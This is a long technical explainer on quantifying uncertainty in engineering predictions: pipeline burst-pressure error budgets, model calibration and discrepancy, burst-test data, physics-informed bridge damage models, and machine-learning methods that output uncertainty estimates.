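A learned model's parameters are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a network can have millions of them. Most have no physical meaning and therefore no true value to estimate. The parameter uncertainty that remains comes from the training data, because a different sample of excavated pipes would have produced different weights and a different prediction.

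Model discrepancy depends on the model's structure, or *architecture*, and on which inputs the developer provides. A model that receives no information about corrosion makes the same prediction for a clean pipe and a corroded pipe with the same echo, however many examples it trains on. Kamariotis and colleagues count the settings a developer chooses before training as part of model form uncertainty. *Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?* argues more generally that prediction errors have several distinct sources even with large random samples from the right population, including a family of models that cannot represent the true relationship.

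Random initialisation has no counterpart in the 2001 list. Training usually starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same data may predict different failure pressures for the same pipe. A developer can measure this spread by repeating the training and reduce it by averaging the models' predictions.

Measurement error affects both the readings that the model receives and the "true" values it learns from, such as the size of a crack measured by a crew in the ditch. Noise in the crew's measurements makes the model look worse in tests than it is. A consistent bias is more dangerous because the model learns it, and tests with the same bias won't reveal it.

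For a model trained on real pipes, interpolation error is the error on pipes unlike any in the training data, while for a model trained on simulations it is only the gap between the model and the simulator. *Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios* (2025) trains neural networks on a limited number of detailed simulations, with bridge dimensions and materials drawn from the Swiss Federal Railways inventory. The networks output a standard deviation that reflects the limited data and the networks' capacity. It does not include the error between the simulations and real bridges, which an engineer has to add.

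### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers also divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from inherent variation, such as next year's wind loads, which more data can describe better but not reduce. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. A single source can contain both. For example, a sensor's random noise is aleatory, while a constant bias is epistemic because someone could find and correct it. If the tool's 40 psi uncertainty consists of 24 psi of noise and 32 psi of bias, averaging four inspections halves the noise but leaves the bias, so the total falls only to 34 psi.

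Kamariotis and colleagues use concrete strength to show how uncertainty about a quantity can change from aleatory to epistemic. Before construction, the uncertainty is aleatory, because nobody fully controls how the concrete is made and the finished structure will differ from the design. Once the building stands, its concrete has a definite strength that engineers can test, so the uncertainty is epistemic, even though the range of plausible strengths may be the same as before.

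Variation in a pipe's wall thickness across 100 similar defects is aleatory if the operator wants to know how many will fail. If the operator is deciding whether to dig up one of them, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the wall there has one thickness and a gauge could measure it. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic also depends on who is asking. *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models* (Du, 2025) treats all the error of a finished model as one source, because the engineer who receives it can neither retrain it nor reduce the noise in its data. The model's developer could do both. Some epistemic uncertainty can't be removed in practice, for example when that would require a destructive test on a structure that has to stay in service.

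Although an analyst might reasonably ignore a label this changeable, *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* supports keeping it because the label shows where further information could reduce the uncertainty.

### Adding variances

If the errors are independent and each one simply shifts the predicted pressure, their variances add, a variance being the square of a standard deviation:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄².

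In the running example, the operator now has four sources of uncertainty. The figures are again invented. The last column gives the failure probability if only that source were removed.

| Source | Standard deviation (psi) | Share of variance | Failure probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 40 | 30% | 0.75% |
| Parametric variability | 30 | 17% | 1.3% |
| Model discrepancy | 50 | 46% | 0.27% |
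| Interpolation error | 20 | 7% | 1.7% |
| All four together | 73.5 | 100% | 2.1% (nothing removed) |

The predicted failure pressure is still 750 psi and the pipe still runs at 600 psi, but the gap is now 2.04 standard deviations instead of 3.75, which raises the failure probability from 0.009 percent to 2.1 percent. Leaving the pipe alone costs about $1 million on average and digging costs $150,000, so the operator should dig.

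The formula squares each source, so the large ones dominate the total. Interpolation error raises it only from 70.7 to 73.5 psi. Even a perfect inspection tool would leave the failure probability at 0.75 percent, above the 0.3 percent threshold. Only removing the model discrepancy completely would justify leaving the pipe, and then only narrowly. An operator who wants fewer digs would therefore gain more from improving the strength model than from buying a better tool. But the 50 psi for discrepancy is the hardest of the four numbers to obtain, because it requires comparing the model with pipes whose real failure pressure is known.

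Labelling the sources as aleatory or epistemic shows where the risk comes from, although the total failure probability stays at 2.1 percent. Suppose an analyst treats measurement error and wall variation, which together come to 50 psi, as chance, and treats discrepancy and interpolation error as ignorance about the model. If the model is exactly right for this kind of pipe, the failure probability is 0.13 percent and the operator should not dig. If the model overestimates strength by 50 psi, the probability is 2.3 percent, and if it overestimates by 100 psi, 16 percent. Averaging over all possible model errors gives 2.1 percent again. More than four-fifths of that risk comes from the 18 percent of cases in which the model overestimates strength by more than 50 psi, and an analyst who uses only the best guess for the model ignores those cases.

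### Errors that move together

A correlation ρ between two sources of error adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance of their sum. Corrosion could easily cause such a correlation by making the tool under-read the crack and the model overestimate the strength of the remaining steel. If measurement error and discrepancy have a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation rises to 86 psi and the failure probability to 4.1 percent. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 140 psi and the failure probability would be 14 percent.

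Errors can also cancel. A model trained on one tool's readings and on real burst pressures learns to compensate for that tool's usual under-reading. With a correlation of −0.5, the total is 58 psi and the failure probability is 0.5 percent. But if the operator changes contractors, the model will apply the old correction to the new tool's readings.

Errors can also be dependent when several learned models are trained on the same data, as Du points out. If one network estimates crack depth and another toughness, and both were trained on the same excavations, the operator should not assume that their errors are independent.

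Correlation between pipes changes how likely it is that many of them will rupture, but not the failure probability of any one pipe. Suppose an operator leaves 100 such pipes in the ground. The expected number of ruptures is about two. If all the errors are independent, there is a 12 percent chance of no ruptures and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten or more. If the model discrepancy is the same for all 100 pipes, because they are the same make and the same model assessed them, the chance of no ruptures rises to 61 percent and the chance of ten or more to about 6 percent.

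### Sampling instead of adding

Adding variances works if each error changes the prediction in proportion to its size. Strength formulas often don't meet this condition, because an extra millimetre of depth matters more in a crack that is already deep. The general method is *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the model, adds a random draw for the discrepancy, and records the failure pressure. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of results below 600 psi is the failure probability. To include correlations, the computer draws the related values together.

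O'Hagan compares propagating input uncertainty with plugging in the mean inputs, using the formula y = sin(x₁) / (1 + exp(x₁ + x₂)), where each input is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Plugging in the two means gives 0.129. Over 10,000 random pairs of inputs, y has an average of 0.117 and a standard deviation of 0.048. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore lowers the best estimate as well as adding a spread. About 80 percent of the variance comes from x₁, 17 percent from x₂ and 3 percent from their interaction. Adding the separate variances would miss the interaction.

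The shift can be large in real applications. O'Hagan also describes a vegetation model that estimates how much carbon England and Wales absorbed in 2000. The plug-in estimate was 9.06 million tonnes. Averaging over uncertain soil and plant properties gave 7.55 million, with a standard deviation of 0.56 million, so the plug-in estimate was about 2.7 standard deviations too high.

For the example pipe, 10,000 draws would give about 206 failures, with a typical sampling error of 14, which is more than enough precision for a decision at 0.3 percent. Smaller probabilities need far more draws. At 0.009 percent, 10,000 draws would produce about one failure, and an estimate within about 10 percent would take more than a million. Running an hour-long simulation a million times is impractical, so engineers sample from a surrogate instead. *Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Reliability Analysis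 of Buried Pipelines* (2025) does this for pipes in moving ground, feeding random ground movements and soil properties to a neural network and counting failures. The estimate then has two errors, one from the finite number of samples and one from the surrogate. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review, describes work that tracks both so that analysts can control the total.

### What the normal assumption hides

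All the failure probabilities above assume normally distributed errors. A sum of many independent errors of similar size tends towards a normal distribution, but the approximation improves most slowly in the tails, where failures lie. For this pipe the assumption now matters little. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same total standard deviation of 73.5 psi gives a failure probability of 2.3 percent instead of 2.1 percent. When the total was 40 psi, the limit lay much further out in the tail, and the same change of distribution multiplied the probability by about 27.

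The problem remains for stronger pipes. For a pipe with a predicted failure pressure of 900 psi and the same total uncertainty, the normal distribution gives a failure probability of 0.002 percent, while the t distribution gives 0.16 percent.

Fat tails often have an ordinary cause, such as a mistake that makes a few predictions badly wrong. Suppose that for one pipe in 200 the inspection misidentifies the defect, and the pipe is 200 psi weaker than predicted. This raises the overall standard deviation only from 73.5 to about 75 psi, but it raises the failure probability of the 900 psi pipe about twentyfold, to 0.05 percent. Such mistakes are too rare to notice from the standard deviation, so an error budget should list them separately, with their own probability.

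### Carrying a surrogate's own error into the failure probability

A *Gaussian process* is a common type of surrogate that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, account for that standard deviation when calculating the failure probability. They assume the surrogate is wrong by a fixed number of standard deviations, calculate the failure probability over the random inputs, and repeat this for several sizes of error. A weighted average of the results gives the overall failure probability, and their spread shows how much it depends on the surrogate.

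In the simplest test, a formula with one random input, the true failure probability is 0.40 percent. A surrogate trained on three points, all far from the failure limit, gave 0.085 percent, about a fifth of the true value, even when the estimate included the surrogate's own uncertainty. With more training points, one of them closer to the limit, it gave 0.51 percent. For a gearbox shaft, a surrogate trained on 200 points gave 0.12 percent, compared with a true value of 0.10 percent. Including a surrogate's uncertainty therefore does not correct the estimate if the surrogate understates that uncertainty near the limit.

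The last test is a loaded bracket whose simulation takes so much computation that the surrogate had only ten training runs. The average failure probability was about 0.16 percent, and its spread was 3.9 times that. Tootchi and Du did not check this against the original simulation, for the same reason. Their new method of handling the surrogate's uncertainty came within 1.5 percent of the result from a large random sample of the same surrogate, while their older method was off by 17 percent. This improvement is small compared with the fivefold error in the three-point test.

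Tootchi and Du recommend more conservative decisions, such as larger safety factors, when the spread is large. An owner who minimises average cost would count the surrogate's uncertainty twice by doing this, because the average failure probability already includes it. The spread is more useful as a sign that a few more simulations near the failure limit could change the decision.

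## Correcting for errors in the physical model

Model discrepancy made up almost half of the variance in the example pipe's error budget, which also assumed that the strength formula is right on average. Statisticians have a standard method for estimating discrepancy from measurements, and it can correct any average error as well as estimate the spread of the errors. It works well when the new case resembles the measured ones, but it is much less reliable for finding out what is wrong with a structure.

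### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan, whose list of six sources the error budget followed, connect a physical model to measurements with one equation:

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for conditions that an engineer can measure or set, such as the depth and length of a corroded patch, and z(x) is a measurement under those conditions, such as the pressure at which a test pipe burst. The model's output is η(x, θ), where θ stands for constants that nobody can measure directly. The discrepancy function δ(x) is the error that remains when θ has its true value, and it can vary with x. The last term, ε, is random noise.

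The original version also multiplies η by an unknown constant. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) drops this constant because an analyst can treat it as one more parameter in θ.

An engineer uses the equation in four steps. The first is to replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, because the later steps need the simulator's output for thousands of values of θ. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, which is to spread the simulator runs evenly over the possible inputs, fit the surrogate, check its accuracy with methods such as cross-validation, and add runs if the accuracy is poor. The computation needed for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs takes about eight times as much.

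Next, before seeing any measurements, the engineer describes what the discrepancy could look like. The usual choice is a Gaussian process with an average of zero and settings for how large the discrepancy can be and how quickly it changes with x. If the physical model's prediction is 30 psi too high for one corroded patch, the process implies a similar error for a slightly deeper patch but gives little information about a very different one.

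The third step uses Bayes' rule to combine these assumptions with the measurements. This gives a *posterior distribution*, the probability of each combination of θ and δ given the data. In practice, a computer draws thousands of samples from it.

To predict a new case, the engineer runs the surrogate with each sampled θ and adds the sampled discrepancy. The results form the predictive distribution for the true value. The engineer should also add the gauge's noise when checking the prediction against a gauge reading, but leave it out when predicting whether the pipe will burst.

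### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

For any value of θ, even an absurd one, the equation fits perfectly if δ(x) equals the difference between reality and the model's output at that θ. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, points out that unlimited measurements would reveal the real process exactly within the measured range, but θ could still be anything. Statisticians call such a parameter *non-identifiable*.

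In a hypothetical example, a formula predicts that a pipe will burst at 750 psi, assuming a steel strength of 60,000 psi, but the pipe bursts at 700 psi. If the predicted pressure is proportional to strength, the steel may have a strength of only 56,000 psi. Alternatively, the steel may have the assumed strength and the formula may overpredict by a constant 50 psi. Both explanations fit the test result, but they imply different burst pressures for a thicker pipe of the same steel. If the formula gives 1,500 psi for that pipe, the first explanation implies 1,400 psi and the second implies 1,450 psi.

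Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study the problem with a "simple machine" that turns effort x into work. The model is work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), which falls further below 0.65x as effort increases. The table shows the estimates of β, with their standard deviations, when an analyst ignores this discrepancy and fits the model to noisy readings.

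| Range of effort | 11 readings | 31 readings | 91 readings | Unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the true value is 3 standard deviations above the estimate with 11 readings and 6.6 above it with 91 readings, because more data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. The estimate also depends on where the readings come from, because the best-fitting line is different in each part of the curve.

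Without a correction to the model, the wrong efficiency value still predicts better than the true one. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The line fitted to efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 3.4, and the line with the true efficiency predicts 3.9. The true value is useful for prediction only when combined with a good estimate of the discrepancy.

When the analyst adds a Gaussian process for the discrepancy, the posterior for β becomes much wider and stops narrowing around the wrong value, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the measured range of 0 to 4, are accurate and improve with more data. More readings in that range don't improve predictions at an effort of 6.

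O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2. An analyst who fits an imperfect model to 91 readings from the early warming phase, again without a discrepancy term, predicts a peak of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Forecasting a structure's remaining life is similar, because the readings come from early in a process and the owner needs to know about its end.

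### Remedies and the assumptions they need

One remedy is to include more prior knowledge about the discrepancy between the physical model and reality. The machine loses nothing at zero effort and more as effort increases, so Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to start at zero and then fall. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. Predicting outside the measured range requires equally good knowledge of the discrepancy there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

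Tuo and Wu instead define the right θ as the value that minimizes the average squared difference between the model and reality over a chosen range. This value is unique in most problems and can be found with enough data. They prove that a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method does not converge to it. According to *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the value that method estimates depends on the assumed Gaussian process, however much data there is. But Tuo and Wu's value is only a best fit. For the simple machine with efforts between 0.1 and 4, it is 0.565, which is useful for predicting work in that range but wrong as a measure of the machine's efficiency.

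Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, leave the discrepancy function out of the fit and score each θ by how badly the model misses the data. A weight determines how strongly those scores narrow the range of plausible values of θ. To set the weight, they simulate data with the kinds of discrepancy they consider possible and adjust it until the intervals contain the target as often as they should. The intervals are reliable only if the real discrepancy is of a kind they simulated. Woody and colleagues say that every method they reviewed needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy.

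Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, propose a more recent method aimed at extrapolation. They compare the measurements with simulator runs at many values of θ and divide the differences into three parts. The first is the difference that remains at the true θ, the second grows in proportion to the error in θ, and the third captures any curvature. To get a unique answer, they fix the average of the first part in advance, usually at zero.

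Researchers tested several methods on mirrors for chipmaking machines, which reflect less light after heating. They fitted the methods to samples heated to 400 degrees or less, then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. The comparison includes a 2017 method by Plumlee, which only lets the discrepancy (the difference between the physical model and reality) take shapes that a small change in the model's parameters, θ, could not produce.

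| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong | 0.011 | 100% |
| Plumlee | 0.023 | 60% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| A Bayesian version of Tuo and Wu's best fit | 0.113 | 0% |

The best-fit method and Plumlee's gave narrow, stable posteriors for θ but had the worst coverage. A narrow posterior is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right parameters. Li and Xiong's predictions were the most accurate by a wide margin, although their 100 percent coverage suggests that their intervals were wider than necessary. The comparison used one material and one split of the data, which a company supplied in a form altered for confidentiality.

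Li and Xiong's results on simulated tests, where the true θ is known, look too accurate. In the first test, an analyst who knew the discrepancy exactly and only had to estimate the slope from 11 noisy readings would have a mean squared error of about 0.0026. Li and Xiong report 0.0001, and more readings did not reduce it. The readings alone cannot explain that accuracy. In all their simulated tests, the true value is exactly in the middle of the range they searched, so a method that tends to settle near the middle would do as well. Tests with the true value off-centre would show whether this explains the result.

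The assumption that the discrepancy averages zero is also strong. The simple machine always produces less work than the ideal line, so its true discrepancy averages below zero. Only a slope of 0.575 gives a zero average over efforts from 0 to 4. Li and Xiong report that their estimates hardly change when they fix the average at a wrong value, but those tests also had the true value in the middle.

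### When a bridge seems to have lost stiffness

Engineers often look for damage by model updating. They adjust the stiffness of each part of a computer model until its natural frequencies match those of the bridge, and they interpret reduced stiffness as damage. Stiffness is then the θ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, and it is similarly hard to tell apart from discrepancy. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* gives the example of a mass on a tensioned wire, where the model does not match the system even with the true mass of 5.45 kg.

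Suppose an engineer models a bridge's supports as rigid, although the real bearings give a little, and this makes the model's frequencies 3 percent too high. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so fitting the model to the measured frequencies will show a stiffness loss of about 6 percent in an undamaged deck. A year of extra recordings will narrow the interval around 6 percent. Adding a discrepancy function would widen the interval, probably enough to include zero loss, but perhaps also enough to include damage that needs repair.

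It is often better to compare the bridge with its own earlier condition. If the fitted stiffness was 94 percent of the design value when the sensors were installed and is 89 percent now, the bridge has lost about 5 percent of its stiffness since then. The rigid-support error affects both figures almost equally, so it mostly cancels. This comparison works only if the discrepancy stays constant, and it does not detect damage that predates the sensors. Detecting earlier damage requires evidence that doesn't depend on the same model, such as tests on concrete cores or direct measurements of how far the bearings move under a truck. The bearing measurements would also reveal the rigid-support error.

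### Measuring discrepancy with burst tests

Model error is easier to measure for pipelines than for bridges because engineers can take a corroded pipe out of service and pressurize it until it bursts. If they first measure the wall thickness, the defect's dimensions and the steel's properties, the difference between the predicted and actual burst pressures is mostly error in the prediction formula.

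Chauhan and Brister (2009), in *A Review of Methods for Assessing the Remaining Strength of Corroded Pipelines*, collected 313 such tests, 133 with real corrosion and 180 with machined defects. They used the measured properties and no safety factor. The table shows how often each formula predicted more strength than the pipe had, excluding 20 unreliable early tests and one on a narrow slit.

| Formula | Tests with too high a prediction | Share of tests |
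|---|---|---|
| SHELL92 | 6 | 2% |
| ASME B31G | 19 | 7% |
| RSTRENG | 21 | 7% |
| PCORRC | 44 | 15% |
| LPC-1 | 62 | 20% |
| Modified ASME B31G | 66 | 21% |

A formula that rarely overestimates strength isn't necessarily accurate. SHELL92 rarely does because its predictions are usually low, but they are also the most scattered. RSTRENG has the least scatter because it uses the measured profile of the corroded area, while the simpler formulas use only its length and greatest depth. Chauhan and Brister note that an average error is easier to correct than scatter because a correction factor can remove it.

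The errors also depend on the defect's depth and type. The estimated chance that Modified B31G predicts at least 10 percent too much strength is 3 percent when the defect is less than 40 percent of the wall deep and 16 percent when it is more than 60 percent deep. Only 5 of the 66 high predictions were for real corrosion. Modified B31G assumes that the missing metal is 85 percent of the defect's length times its depth, but a flat-bottomed machined patch removes all of it. Estimating the discrepancy from machined defects alone would therefore probably give results that are too pessimistic for real ones. The tests included no real corrosion in steel stronger than grade X65, so nobody can check this for the strongest pipes.

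Current practice uses safety margins to compensate for errors in the physical model. When Chauhan and Brister used the minimum specified steel strength, a safety factor of 1.25 or 1.39 and the correct shape for machined patches, every calculated safe pressure was below the actual burst pressure. A learned model that predicts the most likely burst pressure from measured properties has none of these margins, so its developer must estimate the average and spread of the errors.

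In the running example, suppose the strength formula overestimates failure pressure by 30 psi on average. The pipe's expected failure pressure is then 720 psi instead of 750, and with the same total standard deviation of 73.5 psi, its failure probability rises from 2.1 to 5.1 percent. The operator should dig either way, but the bias would change the decision for a pipe with a predicted failure pressure of 805 psi. Its failure probability would appear to be 0.26 percent, just under the 0.3 percent threshold, but would actually be 0.86 percent.

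With enough burst tests, an operator could learn the correction as a function of the defect, δ(x). But the discrepancy is usually assumed to average zero, so far from the tests the estimated correction fades to zero and the prediction returns to the uncorrected formula. The database has only three tests of defects deeper than 60 percent of the wall in the strongest steels, X80 and X100, and both depth and steel strength make over-prediction more likely. The correction would therefore disappear where it is most needed. The uncertainty would grow there, which helps, but it would be more cautious to assume that the formula over-predicts away from the data.

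### Learned models with physics built in

Developers can also put the physics inside the learned model. Braun and colleagues distinguish three basic ways to do this. A developer can train on data that reflect the physics, such as simulations, penalize the model during training for predictions that break a physical law, or design the model so that it cannot break the law. Some developers combine these. The studies in their review consistently report better accuracy than conventional models, but Braun and colleagues find too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits.

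*Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder* (Fernandez-Navamuel, Omella and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with physical law built into it. An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input into a few numbers and one that reconstructs the input from them. In a *variational* autoencoder, the compressed form is a probability distribution. Here, the first network takes a bridge's natural frequencies and mode shapes (the patterns in which it vibrates) and outputs a distribution over seven stiffness factors, five for zones of the deck and two for the bearings. A factor of 1 means the part is undamaged.

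The second half is a standard numerical solver instead of a network. It takes stiffness factors sampled from the distribution and calculates the frequencies and mode shapes of a beam with those properties. Training favors distributions whose samples reproduce the measurements, so it needs no examples of known damage. The factors can also be correlated. Different combinations of damage, such as a softer deck or a softer bearing, can produce nearly the same vibrations, and a model that treated the factors as independent would miss this connection.

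All the data are simulated, using a numerical model of a short concrete bridge on elastic bearings, with added measurement noise and modelling errors. The test data came from a finer simulation than the one inside the autoencoder. The autoencoder's distributions closely matched those from the reference method, sequential Monte Carlo, which is much slower. The distributions also showed when noise was hiding light damage. Once trained, the network produces results in real time, whereas conventional Bayesian updating needs a huge number of simulations for each new set of measurements.

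The match with the reference shows that the network calculates correctly for the assumed bridge, but not that this bridge resembles a real one, because both methods rely on the same kind of physical model. Fernandez-Navamuel and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real bridge, and they leave changes in the environment to future work. They also assume that the bridge vibrates mainly up and down and that damage is at an early stage, so the structure still responds in proportion to its load.

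Every sample obeys the beam equations. If the real bridge does not, for example because a crack opens and closes as traffic passes, every sample will be wrong in the same way, and the spread between them will not reveal the error. Fernandez-Navamuel and colleagues list a mismatch between the real and simulated structures among the reasons why models that give a single answer are often overconfident, and a distribution limited to the wrong physics can be overconfident for the same reason. If the law is imposed as a penalty, enough contrary data can still pull the model away from it when it no longer holds, but if the law is built into the model's structure, more data only helps to select among answers that all obey it.

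A developer can test for this before installation by simulating data with physics that the model lacks, such as the opening and closing crack, and checking whether the intervals still contain the true stiffness. If they do not, the model needs its own discrepancy term, or at least a rule for rejecting measurements that none of its samples can reproduce.

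## Choosing a learned model that reports its uncertainty

An engineer calculated the example pipe's 73.5 psi by hand, combining one figure for each source of error. Some learned models can estimate part of that total themselves, separately for each pipe. Most engineers who want this choose among five families: Gaussian process regression, networks that output a mean and a variance, Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. *Recent advances in uncertainty analysis for prognostics and remaining useful life prediction* (Lin, Yan and Zio, 2026) also covers purely statistical methods and hybrids.

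All five take the same inputs as an ordinary model, such as the height of an echo or the length of a corroded patch, and return a mean and a standard deviation. They calculate the standard deviation differently, so they omit different sources of error. None can account for an error that is undetectable from the training data.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process predicts by similarity to past cases. The developer supplies those cases, each with its inputs and a known outcome, and picks a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

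k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The *prior standard deviation* σ_f is how far outcomes typically stray from an assumed average m before anyone has data. The *length scale* ℓ is the distance over which outcomes stay similar. For n past cases with outcomes y, let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between them, k* the list of kernel values between the new case and each past one, σ_n the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and I the identity matrix. The prediction for the new case x* is then

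mean = m + k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*

The variance starts at its prior value, σ_f², and past cases reduce it by an amount that depends on how close they are to the new case. This variance describes the underlying quantity, so predicting a noisy gauge reading requires adding the noise variance, σ_n².

With one noise-free data point, the standard deviation simplifies to σ_f √(1 − exp(−r²)), where r is the distance from that point, measured in length scales. Suppose the assumed average is 750 psi, the prior standard deviation σ_f is 100 psi, and a single test pipe burst at 700 psi.

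| Distance from the test (length scales) | Predicted pressure (psi) | Standard deviation (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 701 | 20 |
| 1 | 720 | 80 |
| 2 | 743 | 99 |

The last column contains only interpolation error, because the test has no noise. The 20 psi of interpolation error in the pipe's budget would correspond to a defect 0.2 length scales from the nearest test. At two length scales, the test contributes almost nothing to the prediction, which is close to the assumed average.

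The outcomes y do not appear in the variance formula, so the stated uncertainty would be the same if the pipe had burst at 400 psi, unless the developer refitted the kernel. The stated uncertainty therefore depends mostly on the length scale ℓ. If ℓ is 10 percent of the wall thickness and the test defect was 40 percent deep, a defect 42 percent deep gets a standard deviation of 20 psi. If the right length scale is 5 percent, the standard deviation should be 38 psi. Developers usually fit ℓ to the data and treat it as exact, the same shortcut that Kennedy and O'Hagan criticised for physical constants.

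Exact computation becomes slow beyond a few thousand cases. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used it for up to 2,000 cases and summarised larger sets with 200 representative points. Chauhan and Brister's set of 313 burst tests is easily small enough for exact computation.

Engineers have used Gaussian processes as surrogates since the early 2000s. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that designers mostly use the stated uncertainty to choose the next simulation and rarely check it in the finished model, probably because their predictions stay inside a planned range. An operator, by contrast, cannot plan the range of defects a pipe will develop. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues,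 changing the kernel raised or lowered coverage by up to 47 percentage points on cases that the training data did not represent.

### Networks that output a mean and a variance

Neural networks can handle far more data, including raw signals. Giving one a second output, for the variance, is an idea from 1994, according to Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*. During training, the network receives a penalty for each example:

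log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the network outputs, and y is the true value. If its prediction of a burst pressure is off by 30 psi, the penalty is 6.8 for a σ of 10 psi, 3.9 for 30 psi and 4.6 for 90 psi. Training therefore pushes σ towards the size of the typical error for similar inputs, so a network can give clusters of small cracks a wider interval than single cracks.

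This adds almost no computation to ordinary training, but the penalty has side effects. It divides the squared error by σ², so an example with a large σ has little influence on the mean, and the network can assign a large σ to a difficult group of defects instead of learning to predict them. A network that memorises its training examples has small errors on them, so its σ shrinks too. Basora and colleagues cite work that found both overconfident variances and poorer means in such networks.

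Nothing in the penalty represents a shortage of data, either. For a defect unlike any in the training set, σ is just an extrapolation.

A learned model's uncertainty estimates can be accurate when new cases resemble those it was trained on. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network of this type on data from NASA's older simulated aircraft engines. The network's 95 percent intervals contained the true remaining life 93.5 to 95.2 percent of the time across four subsets of the data.

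### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The developer specifies a prior distribution p(θ) for the weights θ, and the training data D update it by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

To make a prediction, a computer draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each and combines the results. Where the data leave several sets of weights plausible, the predictions differ, which adds to the variance of the combined prediction. Most versions also output a noise variance, as in the previous family.

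Nobody can calculate the updated distribution exactly for a network of useful size. *Variational inference* approximates it, typically by giving each weight its own normal distribution and training the centre and width of each, which doubles the number of values to train. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* instead moves step by step through plausible sets of weights and records them as it goes. It is more accurate than variational inference but much slower.

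The prior is a weak point because the weights have no physical meaning. An engineer who knows that thin walls burst sooner cannot easily express this as a belief about one weight among 187,000. The approximations also tend to miss alternative solutions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that variational inference often explores only the area around a single good solution, and they cite reports that the uncertainty from the weights can collapse as a network grows.

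*Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless emphasises Bayesian networks for their "superior performance and potential". The comparisons described below give little support to the claim of superior performance.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers often train networks with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step to discourage memorisation. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on when the network makes predictions. The user runs the same input perhaps 100 times, with different units off each time, and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. The method needs only one trained network, so it is the easiest to add to an existing system.

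The size of the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose a toy network predicts 750 psi as the sum of 100 contributions of 7.5 psi each, scaled up to keep the average at 750 psi when some are dropped. The standard deviation is 25 psi with 10 percent of the contributions dropped, 37.5 psi with 20 percent, and 75 psi with half. These figures are the same whether the network trained on 50 pipes or 50,000. Some versions learn the rate during training, which removes the arbitrary choice but does not guarantee the right spread.

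### Deep ensembles and the variance split

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, with the same design and the same training data but different random starting weights. Each outputs a mean and a variance. The user averages the means for the prediction and combines the variances with this rule:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

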